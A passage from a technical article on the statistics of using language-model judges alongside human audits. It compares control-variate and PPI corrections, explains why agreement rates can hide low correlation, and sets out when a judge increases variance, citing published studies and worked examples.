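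Asking workers a better question can reduce the noise directly. For the summaries, Chaganty and colleagues found that γ was 0.36 when workers corrected the text and the amount they changed was measured, compared with 1.00 when they gave an overall rating. Ratings were also less noisy on a three-point scale than on a five-point one, and more consistent when workers had to edit a faulty summary. But editing cost about $0.40 per summary, while rating cost about $0.15. The amount of editing also measures something different from overall quality, so developers who switch to it change the reward they are training on.

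### Whether a cleverer correction could save more

Chaganty and colleagues prove that for averages, in one specific sense, it can't. Their theorem concerns estimators that are right on average and use only the human and automatic scores of n sampled outputs. It assumes that the outputs are independent random draws, that the noise in different human judgments is unrelated, and that the mean and variance of the automatic score are known. Fix the variance of true quality, the variance of the expert noise, and the covariance between true quality and the automatic score. The control-variate estimator with the best coefficient then has variance

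(Var(Q)(1 − r²) + noise variance)/n

and no other unbiased estimator has a lower *worst-case* variance over all the distributions that share those values.

The control-variate estimator has this variance for every such distribution. One of these distributions is the jointly normal one, for which standard theory shows that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance. Any other unbiased estimator must therefore have at least this variance for at least one of the distributions.

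The theorem leaves room for improvement on particular data. In the normal case, the best prediction of Y from J is a straight line, but when the relationship is curved, a nonlinear correction such as isotonic regression can do better than a linear one. The assumption of unrelated noise can also fail. If one annotator is always harsh, part of the noise can be predicted from who did the rating, and Chaganty and colleagues suggest that modeling individual annotators could improve their estimator.

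The judge also has to score more outputs than the humans do. If both score the same sample and nothing else is known about the judge's average, the best estimator is the plain average of the human scores.

Audits can also be spread unevenly. Kim considers two groups of 500 items, with ρ² = 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, and the same variance of human ratings in both. Matching the precision of 200 human ratings takes at least 94 audits, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Using a single rate for both groups would take about 101 by the same formula. The best rates are proportional to the standard deviation of the residual, so the second group, whose residual variance is 3.5 times as large, gets nearly twice the rate.

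That is a small gain for the extra complication. Kim finds a reduction of up to 12.9% when the two values of ρ² are 0.8 and 0.1, and just over 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3. A poor allocation can lose much more than that. One plan that puts most of the ratings where the judge is already good needs 195 ratings to reach the same precision.

### Savings that researchers have measured

All the measurements below concern averages in evaluation, such as a system's mean rating or the share of comparisons it wins. They test the link between correlation and variance and show what correlations real judges reach. None of them involved training a model on corrected rewards, so they can't show how much those rewards would improve a trained model.

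Chaganty and colleagues collected about 10,000 human judgments for their test, which predates language-model judges. Their automatic scores mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text. Using these scores saved 7 to 13% of the human judgments. For one question-answering system, the correlation between human judgments of single answers and ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, was 0.31. If we treat 0.31 as the correlation with true quality, the formula gives a saving of about 5% at γ = 0.95.

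ROUGE-L rarely gave a high score to a wrong answer, but 56% of the distinct answers examined were correct and still scored below 0.5, often because they used different words from the reference.

They then tested whether the human ratings or the automatic scores limited data efficiency more, using the average of the two or three available ratings as a stand-in for the truth. The actual data efficiency was 1.08 to 1.15. With noiseless human ratings and the existing scores, it would have been 1.4 to 1.7. With a perfect automatic score and the existing human ratings, it would have been 2.4 to 7.3. Better scores would have helped more than better ratings, although the average is only a rough measure of the truth and shares its noise with the ratings it is supposed to predict, which overstates the benefit of a perfect score.

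Language-model judges do better, though by less than one might expect. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated how often people prefer one chatbot's answers to another's. They used human votes from two public collections, Chatbot Arena and MT Bench, and compared four judges: GPT-4 and three *reward models*, which are smaller models trained to score answers. For every pair of chatbots with at least 100 votes (121 pairs in Chatbot Arena and 14 in MT Bench), they computed ρ² between the votes and the judge's predictions. The averages, which they call the human annotation saving ratio, were:

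| Judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-2B | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| GRM-2B, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork-8B | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

The best saving without fine-tuning, 12.2%, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.35, and the 24.8% saving with fine-tuning corresponds to 0.50. To fine-tune a reward model for comparisons involving a given chatbot, Zhou and colleagues trained it on votes about all the other chatbots. The improvement therefore extended to a chatbot whose answers were not in the training data, as when someone tests a new model. But those answers were to questions from the same benchmark, and the improvement might be harder to achieve on new kinds of questions.

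Because ρ here is the correlation with single votes, it's hard to tell how much of the gap to 100% comes from the judges. In the simplified picture with two kinds of comparison, a saving of 24.8% is possible only if people split at least 75 to 25. If the real votes are not much more lopsided than that, the fine-tuned judge's saving is close to the maximum. The researchers also ran a version with GPT-4 as the expert and the reward models as judges. GRM-2B's saving on Chatbot Arena was then 22.8%, more than twice its saving with human votes. Less noise in the expert's scores could explain the difference, but so could biases that the two models share.

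Zhou and colleagues also checked how well ρ² predicted the actual saving. They repeated each evaluation 1,000 times with random subsets of the votes and plotted the mean squared error against the number of human labels, with and without the judge. If the saving ratio is s, multiplying the label counts of the curve without the judge by 1 − s should place it on the curve with the judge. The curves coincided almost perfectly, even though they estimated λ from the labelled votes.

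This is good evidence for the formula, but weaker evidence that developers can forecast their saving from a small pilot, as the paper suggests, because s came from all the available votes. With 100 labels and an observed correlation of 0.35, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.51, so the saving could be from 3% to 26%. The finite size of the pool did not affect the test, because the error was measured against the average of the same pool of votes. The saving should therefore equal the full ρ², and it does.

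Divekar and Majumder (2026), in *PRECISE*, report a larger gain. They estimated the share of a product search engine's top four results that are relevant. People labelled the results for 30 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results for 60,000. Over 50 random draws of the labelled set, the standard error was 4.45 percentage points with the human labels alone and 3.50 with Claude's judgments added.

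The standard error fell by 21% and the variance by 38%, so the 30 labels gave the same precision as about 49 would have given alone. In a large pool, this reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.62. Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, lowered the standard error to 3.86 for $79 instead of $946. A conventional ranking model that cost under $5 lowered it only to 4.26.

A standard error from 50 draws is uncertain by about 10%, so these figures are rough. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. A second table gives Sonnet a standard error of 3.45 with 300 judged queries, 3.67 with 3,000 and 4.45 with 60,000, and 4.45 would mean no gain. With a well-chosen λ, more judged queries should never increase the error. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, repeats the 3.50 and omits the conflicting value.

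Both papers report that the benefit levels off at about 100 judged queries for each labelled one. The finite-pool formula suggests that it levels off sooner. With a correlation of 0.62, the standard error should be about 3.60 with ten judged queries per label, 3.51 with a hundred and 3.50 with two thousand. Fifty draws are far too few to detect such differences, and the smallest pool would probably have been enough.

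The judges in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models may well correlate better with experts, up to the limit set by expert noise, but a recent model won't necessarily have a high correlation. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), three computer scientists and an AI judge scored 60 written forecasts using the same rubric. The correlation between the human and AI scores was 0.34, which at p = 0.1 would save about 10% of the variance. With only 60 items, the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.09 and 0.55. The judge's scores differed from the human ones by only 0.75 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 10. "Why a high agreement rate can hide a low correlation" explains how scores can be that close and still have a low correlation.

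## Why a high agreement rate can hide a low correlation

A judge's scores can be close to an expert's because neither set of scores varies much. If an expert gives every forecast between 4 and 6 points out of 10, a judge that gives every forecast a 5 is never more than a point off. But its scores are the same for better and worse forecasts, so they can't reduce the variance of a reward.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that developers often justify a judge by its high agreement with people. "Agreement" can mean at least four things, and only one of them determines the variance reduction.

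### Four meanings of agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of outputs to which the judge and the expert give the same score.

*Chance-corrected agreement* allows for matches that would happen anyway. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge's scores would match the expert's after being shuffled at random among the outputs. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than shuffling.

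*Correlation*, ρ, measures how closely the two scores follow a straight line.

*Equality of averages*, or the absence of bias, means that the judge's average score equals the expert's.

With the best λ and m, the residual variance is Var(Y)(1 − ρ²), so for a given Var(Y) it depends only on the correlation ρ. Bias has no effect because m offsets it, and neither percentage agreement nor kappa appears in the formula.

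Percentage agreement does matter if developers use a pass/fail judge's raw score (λ = 1 and m = 0). The squared residual is then 0 when the two verdicts match and 1 when they don't, so

E[D²] = 1 − agreement

With audits alone, the variance is Var(Y), which equals b(1 − b) if the expert passes a share b of the outputs. A disagreement rate of 10% is small compared with the variance of 0.25 at b = 0.5, but not compared with the variance of 0.09 at b = 0.9.

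### Two judges that are right nine times in ten

Take 1,000 outputs of which the expert passes half. The judge also passes half, and its errors are split evenly:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Judge fails | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The judge and the expert agree on 90% of the outputs. The covariance of their scores is the share of outputs that both pass minus the product of their pass rates, or 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. Each score has a variance of 0.25, so ρ = 0.20/0.25 = 0.80. The variance of Y − J is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for Y, so subtracting even the raw judge score removes most of the audit noise.

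Now let both pass 90%, with the same number of errors:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Judge fails | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Agreement is still 90%, but the covariance is only 0.85 − 0.81 = 0.04. Each score has a variance of 0.09, so ρ = 0.44. The variance of Y − J is again 0.10, which is now higher than the variance of Y, 0.09. Using the raw judge therefore gives a higher variance than using audits alone. The section "When the judge makes the variance worse than audits alone" gives the general condition.

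With λ* = 0.44 and m* = 0.50, the residual variance falls to 0.072. The guess is 0.94 for outputs the judge passes and 0.50 for those it fails, because the expert passes half of the judge's failures. The raw score gives all of the judge's failures a zero. At p = 0.1, the variance of the reward is 0.90 with audits alone, 0.99 with the raw judge and 0.74 with the best coefficient. The best coefficient therefore reduces the variance by 18% relative to audits alone, compared with 58% when the judge and the expert each pass half the outputs.

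If judge and expert pass the same share b, then

ρ = 1 − (1 − agreement)/(2b(1 − b))

At 90% agreement, the correlation is 0.80 for b = 0.5, 0.69 for b = 0.8 and 0.44 for b = 0.9. For b = 0.95 it is −0.05, because the judge and the expert never fail the same output.

Kappa equals ρ in both tables. For pass/fail scores, the two are equal when the judge and expert have the same pass rate, and otherwise kappa is closer to zero. Kappa is therefore a much better warning of low correlation than percentage agreement, and its square is a cautious estimate of ρ².

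### High agreement with no information

A judge that passes every item agrees 95% of the time with an expert who passes 95% of them. The judge's score has no variance, so its correlation with the expert's score is undefined, and kappa is zero. Like the judge in the earlier example with a 90% pass rate, this judge does no better than a constant.

A judge can also have the right average and still have zero correlation with the expert. For example, a judge that passed a random 95% of the outputs, regardless of their content, would have no bias and would agree with the same expert 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Dorner and colleagues prove that such an unbiased, uncorrelated judge exists for any agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%. Developers can't use its zero bias because they don't know about it beforehand. They would have to estimate the bias from audits, which for this judge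 is as hard as estimating the expert's average directly.

A judge that usually agrees with experts can also be biased. At 90% agreement, its average can be as much as ten points too high for one model and ten points too low for another. Developers who ranked models by the judge's averages alone would need about 99% agreement on every model to be sure of correctly ordering two whose true scores differ by two points. In one comparison, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Llama had answered 79% of the questions correctly, but the resulting ranking put the ten best models badly out of order.

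### A biased judge with a high correlation

Low agreement can also hide a high correlation. The earlier judge that scored every answer 0.2 too high never agrees with the expert, and its kappa is at best zero. But its correlation is 1, so a constant correction removes its error completely. Zhou and colleagues saw a milder version in real evaluators, which reduced the number of human labels needed even though their own win-rate estimates were badly biased.

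For a pass/fail judge, bias can even come with a better correlation. The three judges below all agree with the expert on 90% of outputs, and the expert passes 90%:

| Judge | Bias in points | κ | ρ | Best residual variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | +10 | 0 | undefined | 0.090 |
| Splits its errors evenly | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.072 |
| Fails every bad output and 100 good ones | −10 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.050 |

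The strict judge in the last row is the most useful, even though its average is wrong. The expert passes every output the judge passes, so the only uncertainty is about the 200 outputs the judge fails, half of which are good.

### Why balanced accuracy is not enough

Three numbers fully describe how a pass/fail judge relates to the expert: the expert's pass rate, the share of good outputs that the judge passes (*sensitivity*), and the share of bad outputs that it fails (*specificity*). Mani and colleagues use an equivalent set: the judge's pass rate, the share of its pass verdicts that are correct, and the share of its fail verdicts that are correct. The agreement rate is a single number, so it can't fully describe the relationship.

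Percentage agreement is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the numbers of good and bad outputs. When 90% of outputs are good, it mostly measures sensitivity. In the second two-by-two table above, sensitivity is 94% and specificity is 50%. Their unweighted average, *balanced accuracy*, is 72%, which reflects the judge's quality better than the 90% agreement rate does. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that balanced accuracy is the right metric for language-model judges.

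For the purpose of reducing variance, balanced accuracy is an improvement but still not sufficient. Dorner and colleagues prove that, with B for balanced accuracy,

4b(1 − b)(2B − 1)² ≤ ρ² ≤ |2B − 1|

For the second table, this places ρ² between 0.07 and 0.44, and the actual value is 0.20. The range is wide because correlation also depends on the pass rate. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 90% on any mix of outputs, but its correlation with the expert is 0.80 when half the outputs are good and only 0.62 when 90% are. In the second case, out of 1,000 outputs, the judge fails 90 of the 900 good ones and 90 of the 100 bad ones, so half of the outputs it fails are actually good.

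Developers can avoid all this by calculating ρ itself. It uses the same audited outputs as the agreement rate and takes no extra labels.

### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner and colleagues prove that, when evaluating the newest models, a judge that is no more accurate than the model it grades can't cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half, which is less than many developers hope for.

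They consider estimating a model's average score when experts have marked a random sample of its outputs pass or fail. The estimator must be right on average and can use only the expert and judge scores, not the content of the outputs. For a pass/fail judge, they prove that no such estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best coefficient. However many outputs the judge scores, adding its scores is then equivalent to multiplying the number of expert labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), so a limit on ρ² also limits how many labels the judge can save.

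The judge and the model are compared using the judge's agreement rate and the model's pass rate. When the judge grades against its own answers, its agreement rate on yes/no questions equals its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the agreement rate can be higher than its accuracy, because the judge still correctly marks the model wrong when the two choose different wrong answers.

The bound is:

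if 0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

Dorner and colleagues prove it by checking every point where ρ² could reach its maximum. For a pass/fail judge there is a shorter argument.

A judge that passed everything would agree with the expert at rate b. If the actual judge agrees no more often than that, changing all its fail verdicts to passes wouldn't lower its agreement, so at least half of the outputs it fails must be good. Because it also agrees with the expert at least 50% of the time, at least half of the outputs it passes must be good.

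Let g be the share of good outputs among those with a given verdict. The expert's scores in that group have variance g(1 − g), which is at least (1 − g)/2 because g is at least one half. Averaged over the two groups, 1 − g is the overall failure rate, 1 − b. The variance that the judge leaves unexplained is therefore at least (1 − b)/2. Dividing by Var(Y) = b(1 − b) gives

1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b), or ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b)

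This limit on ρ² never exceeds one half. At a pass rate of 90% it is 0.44, which the strict judge reaches. At a pass rate of 60% it is 0.17. The limit doesn't apply to the judge with ρ² = 0.64 in the first two-by-two table, because that judge's 90% agreement is well above the 50% pass rate.

The limit on ρ² comes from the two scores themselves, so it also applies to corrected rewards. At p = 0.1, such a judge can reduce the variance by at most 45%.

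A judge can easily do much worse. Suppose it answers 80% of yes/no questions correctly, and the model gets those right plus half of the rest. The judge then marks the model wrong only on questions where the model is right and the judge is wrong. The correlation is −0.11, and using the judge reduces variance by about 1% even with the best coefficient. When the model is right wherever the judge is, as here, ρ² can't exceed one ninth if the judge's accuracy is above 50%. Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that real classifiers are often close to this pattern, because the better one gets almost everything right that the weaker one does.

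The experiments used leading models from 2024. On MMLU, the highest possible multiplier was below two, often far below, except when a leading model graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT Bench, it came close to two for some models but never reached it. Newer models would give different multipliers, but the bound should still hold because it depends on how the judge compares with the model it grades rather than on how capable either is.

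### How a judge can escape the bound

The most useful way to raise the multiplier is to use a judge that is more accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that the multiplier is at most 2/ε if the judge makes at least ε times as many errors as the model and b is still at least one half. A judge with half as many errors could therefore make each label worth up to four. Such a judge is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge, or when a strong judge grades a cheaper, weaker model.

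The theorem's limit can also fail for a judge that agrees with the expert less than half the time. A judge that is always wrong has a correlation of −1, and a negative λ makes it as useful as a perfect judge. The theorem therefore requires agreement of at least 50%.

Graded scores help, but only to a limited extent. Dorner and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 405B's pass/fail verdicts on MMLU with the probability it gave to the graded model's answer. This improved the multiplier for every model they tested, but it stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. They also prove that the limit of two still holds for graded scores under a similar condition on accuracy.

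Finally, a judge that is weaker overall than the model it grades may still be stronger on some topics, and developers can treat those topics separately. This rarely helped much. The multiplier stayed below two in all 57 MMLU subjects when GPT-4 graded two stronger models, and exceeded two in six subjects when Claude graded GPT-4, the weaker model.

### Correcting with error rates instead

Developers can also estimate a pass rate without residuals, by measuring how often the judge errs and working backwards from its verdicts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two approaches. The error-rate version, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing:

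true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second two-by-two table this gives (0.90 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.944 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.90, as it should.

The formula uses sensitivity and specificity separately, so an overall agreement rate isn't enough. Specificity can be hard to measure because it depends only on the bad outputs. With a 90% pass rate, 100 audits would include only about ten bad outputs.

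Correction by residuals needs much less. With λ = 1, the estimate requires only the average of Y − J, which is the judge's bias with the sign reversed. With a very large judged pool, its variance for each label is

Var(Y − J) = 1 − agreement − bias²

so agreement affects how precise the estimate is, but not whether it is right on average. Choosing the best λ also requires the covariance of the two scores and the variance of the judge's.

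Error-rate correction is noisier as well. With a very large judged pool, the formulas of Chen and colleagues reduce to these variances for each label:

- best residual correction: Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)
- error-rate correction: Var(Y)(1 − ρ²)/ρ²

Error-rate correction therefore beats the labels alone only if ρ² is above one half. By the bound of Dorner and colleagues, ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model. Agreement is 90% in both two-by-two tables, but the correction reduces the variance from 0.25 to 0.14 in the first and raises it from 0.09 to 0.37 in the second. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which recommends an error-rate correction, also finds that it beats human labels only for some error rates and pass rates, and that its advantage is largest near a pass rate of one half.

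Chen and colleagues prove that even the raw residual correction has lower variance than the error-rate correction for any imperfect judge whose sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The claim is weaker in the summary of the conference version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, where residual correction is described as more reliable "often, though not always". One exception is a judge that is always wrong, because its error rates give the true pass rate exactly but its raw residuals are very noisy.

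In a test on human votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged Claude Opus 4 against three other models, and the estimators used about 10% of the votes as labels. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals for the win rate had an average width of 0.27 to 0.30 with the best residual correction and 0.76 to 0.96 with the error-rate correction. The error-rate intervals barely narrow down the win rate, which must lie between 0 and 1. They were so wide because the error-rate formula divides by the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus 1. That sum was between 1.14 and 1.46, so dividing by 0.14 to 0.46 magnified any error in the numerator two to seven times.

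The judges' error rates also varied between comparisons. GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 0.74 when Claude was compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.44 when Claude was compared with Qwen3-235B. With about 50 labels per comparison, part of that gap could be chance, but it suggests that developers shouldn't reuse error rates from one comparison in another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), which also builds error rates into its estimate, includes an extension that lets those rates differ between groups of outputs.

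## When the judge makes the variance worse than audits alone

A judge can raise the variance only if its coefficient λ is wrong, because the best coefficient, λ*, is by definition at least as good as ignoring the judge (λ = 0). Developers can get λ wrong either by fixing it in advance, typically at 1, or by estimating it from too few audits. A badly chosen fixed λ can easily raise the audit noise by 40%. Estimating λ from 50 audits raises the noise by at most 2 to 4% if the scores are normally distributed, but the increase can be larger for skewed pass/fail scores.

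### A coefficient that is too large

When m is the best constant for the chosen λ, the mean squared residual is Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, J) + λ² Var(J). With audits alone it is Var(Y). So the judge does harm when

λ² Var(J) > 2λ Cov(Y, J)

If the correlation and λ are both positive, dividing by λ Var(J) gives

λ > 2λ*

The parabola is symmetric around λ*, so the variance at λ = 2λ* is the same as at λ = 0. Any coefficient with the wrong sign, however small, makes the variance higher than with audits alone.

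For the judge's raw scores, λ is 1, and the condition becomes

ρ < (standard deviation of J)/(2 × standard deviation of Y)

If the two standard deviations are equal, using the judge raises the variance whenever the correlation is below 0.5. Suppose both scores have variance 1 and ρ = 0.3:

| λ | Mean squared residual | Variance of the reward at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (audits alone) | 1.00 | 10.0 |
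| 0.3 (best) | 0.91 | 9.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 13.6 |

The best coefficient λ reduces variance by 8% compared with audits alone, while using the raw score increases it by 36%. Even the best λ helps only a little when the judge is weak, so a wrong λ can add several times as much variance as the best one removes.

At λ = 1, the correlation limit of 0.5 rises or falls with the standard deviation of the judge's scores. If that standard deviation is half the expert's, the judge reduces variance at any correlation above 0.25. A judge whose standard deviation is more than twice the expert's increases variance even if the correlation is perfect.

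The spread of pass/fail scores depends on the pass rate. The earlier judge with 90% agreement and a 90% pass rate increased the variance because its correlation with the expert, 0.44, was below 0.5. But a correlation above 0.5 isn't always enough. When 90% of outputs are good, the earlier judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a correlation of 0.62. It passes only 82% of outputs, so its verdicts vary more than the expert's, and it would need a correlation of 0.64 to match the variance of audits alone.

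All of this assumes that developers adjust m. If they leave it at 0, a constant error can make even a good judge worse than audits alone. For example, if a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the medical expert's and the same standard deviation (0.2), but are 0.2 too high on average, using the raw scores leaves a mean squared residual of 0.056, compared with 0.04 for audits alone.

### Two analyses in which plain PPI lost

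The original PPI fixes λ at 1, and Angelopoulos and colleagues devote an appendix of that paper to cases where it does worse than the labels alone. With n labelled items and a separate set of N unlabelled ones, PPI gives a narrower interval for an average when

Var(J)/N + Var(Y − J)/n < Var(Y)/n

When N is very large, this reduces to Var(Y − J) < Var(Y), the condition given above for raw scores. For a pass/fail judge that errs equally often on good and bad outputs, they find that the error rate must be below 25% when half the outputs are good, and below about 9.5% when a tenth or nine-tenths are good.

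They then showed on real data that PPI can do slightly worse than using the labels alone. In one analysis, they estimated how much of the Amazon had lost its forest, using satellite-based predictions and a small number of hand-labelled locations. When they replaced the original prediction model, a gradient-boosted tree, with a linear regression, PPI needed 40 labels to reject the same hypothesis as in the main analysis, while using the labels alone required 35.

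The other failure came from too little unlabelled data rather than a bad model. The task was to relate chemical modifications of proteins to their structure, using predictions based on AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures. When Angelopoulos and colleagues kept the predictions but cut the unlabelled set to 1,000 items, PPI needed 869 labels to reject the hypothesis, compared with 652 using labels alone.

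That analysis estimated an odds ratio, but the formula for an average shows why a small unlabelled set hurts. With equal spreads, PPI helps only if

ρ > (1 + n/N)/2

At a correlation of 0.8, PPI no longer reduces variance once there are more than 60% as many labels as unlabelled items. When the two numbers are equal, even a perfect judge doesn't help. The corrected reward doesn't have this limit, because it doesn't depend on a separate estimate of the judge's average.

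### The claim that tuning never loses

PPI++ estimates λ, which is meant to keep the judge from making the variance worse than it would be with audits alone. PPI++ claims in its abstract that its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data".

The argument has two steps. First, Angelopoulos and colleagues put the best λ into the variance formula. For an average, n times the variance is then

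Var(Y) − Cov(Y, J)²/((1 + r) Var(J))

where r is the value that n/N approaches as both sets grow. The term after the minus sign is a square divided by a positive number, so it can't be negative, and the result can't exceed Var(Y). Second, they show that the estimated λ approaches λ* as the number of labels grows, and that the tuned estimate then has the same limiting distribution as if λ* had been known from the start.

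The second step depends on the large-sample condition. The error in λ is typically of order 1/√n, and it multiplies a difference between two averages of the judge's scores, which is also of order 1/√n. The product is of order 1/n, so as n grows it becomes negligible compared with the estimate's own error, which is of order 1/√n. At n = 20 it is not yet negligible, and PPI++ is most attractive when labels are that scarce.

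The PPI++ simulations of mean estimation were very unlikely to reveal the problem. Even the noisiest predictions had a correlation of 0.45 with the labels, so tuning should help on those data with as few as eight labels. The simulations also used only 100 trials per setting, too few to detect a loss of a few percent.

### What it costs to estimate the coefficient

Mani and colleagues calculated the exact variance for a finite number of labels. They first assume that the two scores are jointly Gaussian and that the unlabelled set is so large that the judge's mean and variance are known. λ is the covariance between the two scores in the n labelled items, divided by the judge's known variance.

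The wrong-coefficient formula gives their result quickly. An error in λ adds (λ − λ*)² Var(J) to the residual variance. For Gaussian data, the average of this cost over all the samples that the developers might have drawn is Var(Y)(1 + ρ²)/(n − 1). So n times the variance of the estimated average is

Var(Y) × [1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1)]

The judge helps if the gain, ρ², is larger than the cost, (1 + ρ²)/(n − 1). Rearranging gives

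ρ > 1/√(n − 2)

For a negative correlation, the same condition applies to its absolute value. Mani and colleagues also analyse *cross-fitting*, which splits the labels into two halves, estimates λ on each half, and uses it to correct the other half. Each λ comes from only n/2 labels, so the threshold rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2).

| Labels n | Lowest useful ρ, one sample | Lowest useful ρ, cross-fitting | Variance added by a useless judge, one sample | Variance added by a useless judge, cross-fitting |
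|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 11% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 5% | 11% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 2% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 1% | 2% |

A useless judge, with ρ = 0, is the worst case. Its best coefficient is zero, but the estimated coefficient is almost never exactly zero, so some of the judge's noise gets into the result.

For the judge with ρ = 0.3 and unit variances, the best λ leaves a residual variance of 0.91. Estimating λ from 20 labels raises the effective variance to 0.97, and cross-fitting raises it to 1.03, slightly worse than the 1.00 obtained with no judge. Fixing λ at 1, which takes the weak judge's raw scores at full weight, would have been much worse, with a variance of 1.40.

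Having a limited number of judged items has little effect on the threshold. For a single Gaussian sample, Mani and colleagues replace n − 2 in the threshold with n − 2 − 8(n − 1)/(N − 1). With 20 labels and 1,000 unlabelled items, the threshold is still 0.24.

### The older inflation factor

Simulation researchers knew about this cost decades ago. Mani and colleagues note that an inflation factor published by Lavenberg and Welch in 1981 implies the same threshold as theirs for a single Gaussian sample. It applies to ordinary regression, where the labelled items supply both the covariance and the judge's variance. With one control variate, the residual variance becomes

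Var(Y)(1 − ρ²) × (n − 2)/(n − 3)

which is below Var(Y) exactly when ρ² is above 1/(n − 2).

The two methods have the same thresholds, but their variances differ above them. At ρ = 0.8 and n = 20, with Var(Y) = 1, ordinary regression gives 0.38, and dividing by the known variance of the whole pool gives 0.45. When the labelled items happen to have widely spread judge scores, their covariance with the expert's scores tends to be too large as well, and dividing by the variance of the same items cancels much of that error. With a good judge, developers should therefore estimate both the covariance and the variance in λ from the audits, even though the full pool gives a more precise value of Var(J).

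The regression result also applies to corrected rewards. Suppose developers fit λ and m to n earlier audits by ordinary regression and then use them on new outputs. For Gaussian scores, errors in the fitted line multiply the mean squared residual by (1 + 1/n) × (n − 2)/(n − 3). With audits alone, developers still have to estimate m, and the error in that estimate multiplies the mean squared residual by 1 + 1/n. Both cases share this factor, so it cancels in the comparison and the threshold is again 1/√(n − 2).

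### Scores that don't follow a bell curve

For cross-fitting, Mani and colleagues also derive an exact variance that holds for almost any distribution of scores. It has four parts:

- the variance from the labels alone
- minus the gain from the judge, which is proportional to ρ²
- plus a loss proportional to the mean squared error of the estimated covariance
- plus a term for the dependence between the two halves, which is zero for Gaussian data and never negative

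If the mean squared error of the estimated covariance is larger than the squared covariance, using the judge gives a higher variance than audits alone. If the judge's scores are independent of the expert's, the variance rises by the fraction 2/(n − 2) for any distribution, the same increase as in the Gaussian case.

For an informative judge, the shape of the score distribution matters a great deal. The covariance is hard to estimate when a few items with extreme scores from both judge and expert account for most of it. This happens with pass/fail scores when the pass rate is high. In the earlier table where judge and expert each pass 90% of outputs and agree on 90%, the correlation of 0.44 comes mainly from the 5% of outputs that both fail. A sample of 20 labels contains, on average, only one of these outputs.

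Under the Gaussian rule, a correlation of 0.44 is enough for cross-fitting to help with about 15 labels. But with the table's values, the exact formula gives a break-even point of about 55 labels, and with 20 labels the variance is 35% higher than from the labels alone. When outputs rarely fail, the number of failures among the audits is a better guide to whether cross-fitting will help than the number of audits.

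Mani and colleagues tested the theory on real data by repeatedly drawing small labelled samples from two datasets used in the PPI++ paper, with 50,000 draws for each setting. In the AlphaFold data, the labels are binary and their correlation with the predictions is 0.81. Even with that correlation, reducing the mean squared error took at least 10 labels when all the labels served both purposes, and at least 20 with cross-fitting. The Gaussian thresholds would have been 4 and 8. On a dataset of galaxy images, the observed thresholds were 6 and 12. The appendix mentions drawing 2n items for sample splitting, so the cross-fitting figures may count only one of the two halves.

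Some deliberately noisier versions of the predictions beat the labels alone only once there were enough labels. Others still did worse than the labels alone at the largest sample sizes tested, just under 50 labels.

### Using the same audits twice

Fitting λ on the same labels that it then corrects avoids the cost of splitting, and in these tests it usually gave a smaller error than cross-fitting. But it causes the small bias mentioned earlier, which Mani and colleagues derive exactly. For a pass/fail judge with pass rate q, their formula simplifies to

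bias = (2q − 1) × λ*/n

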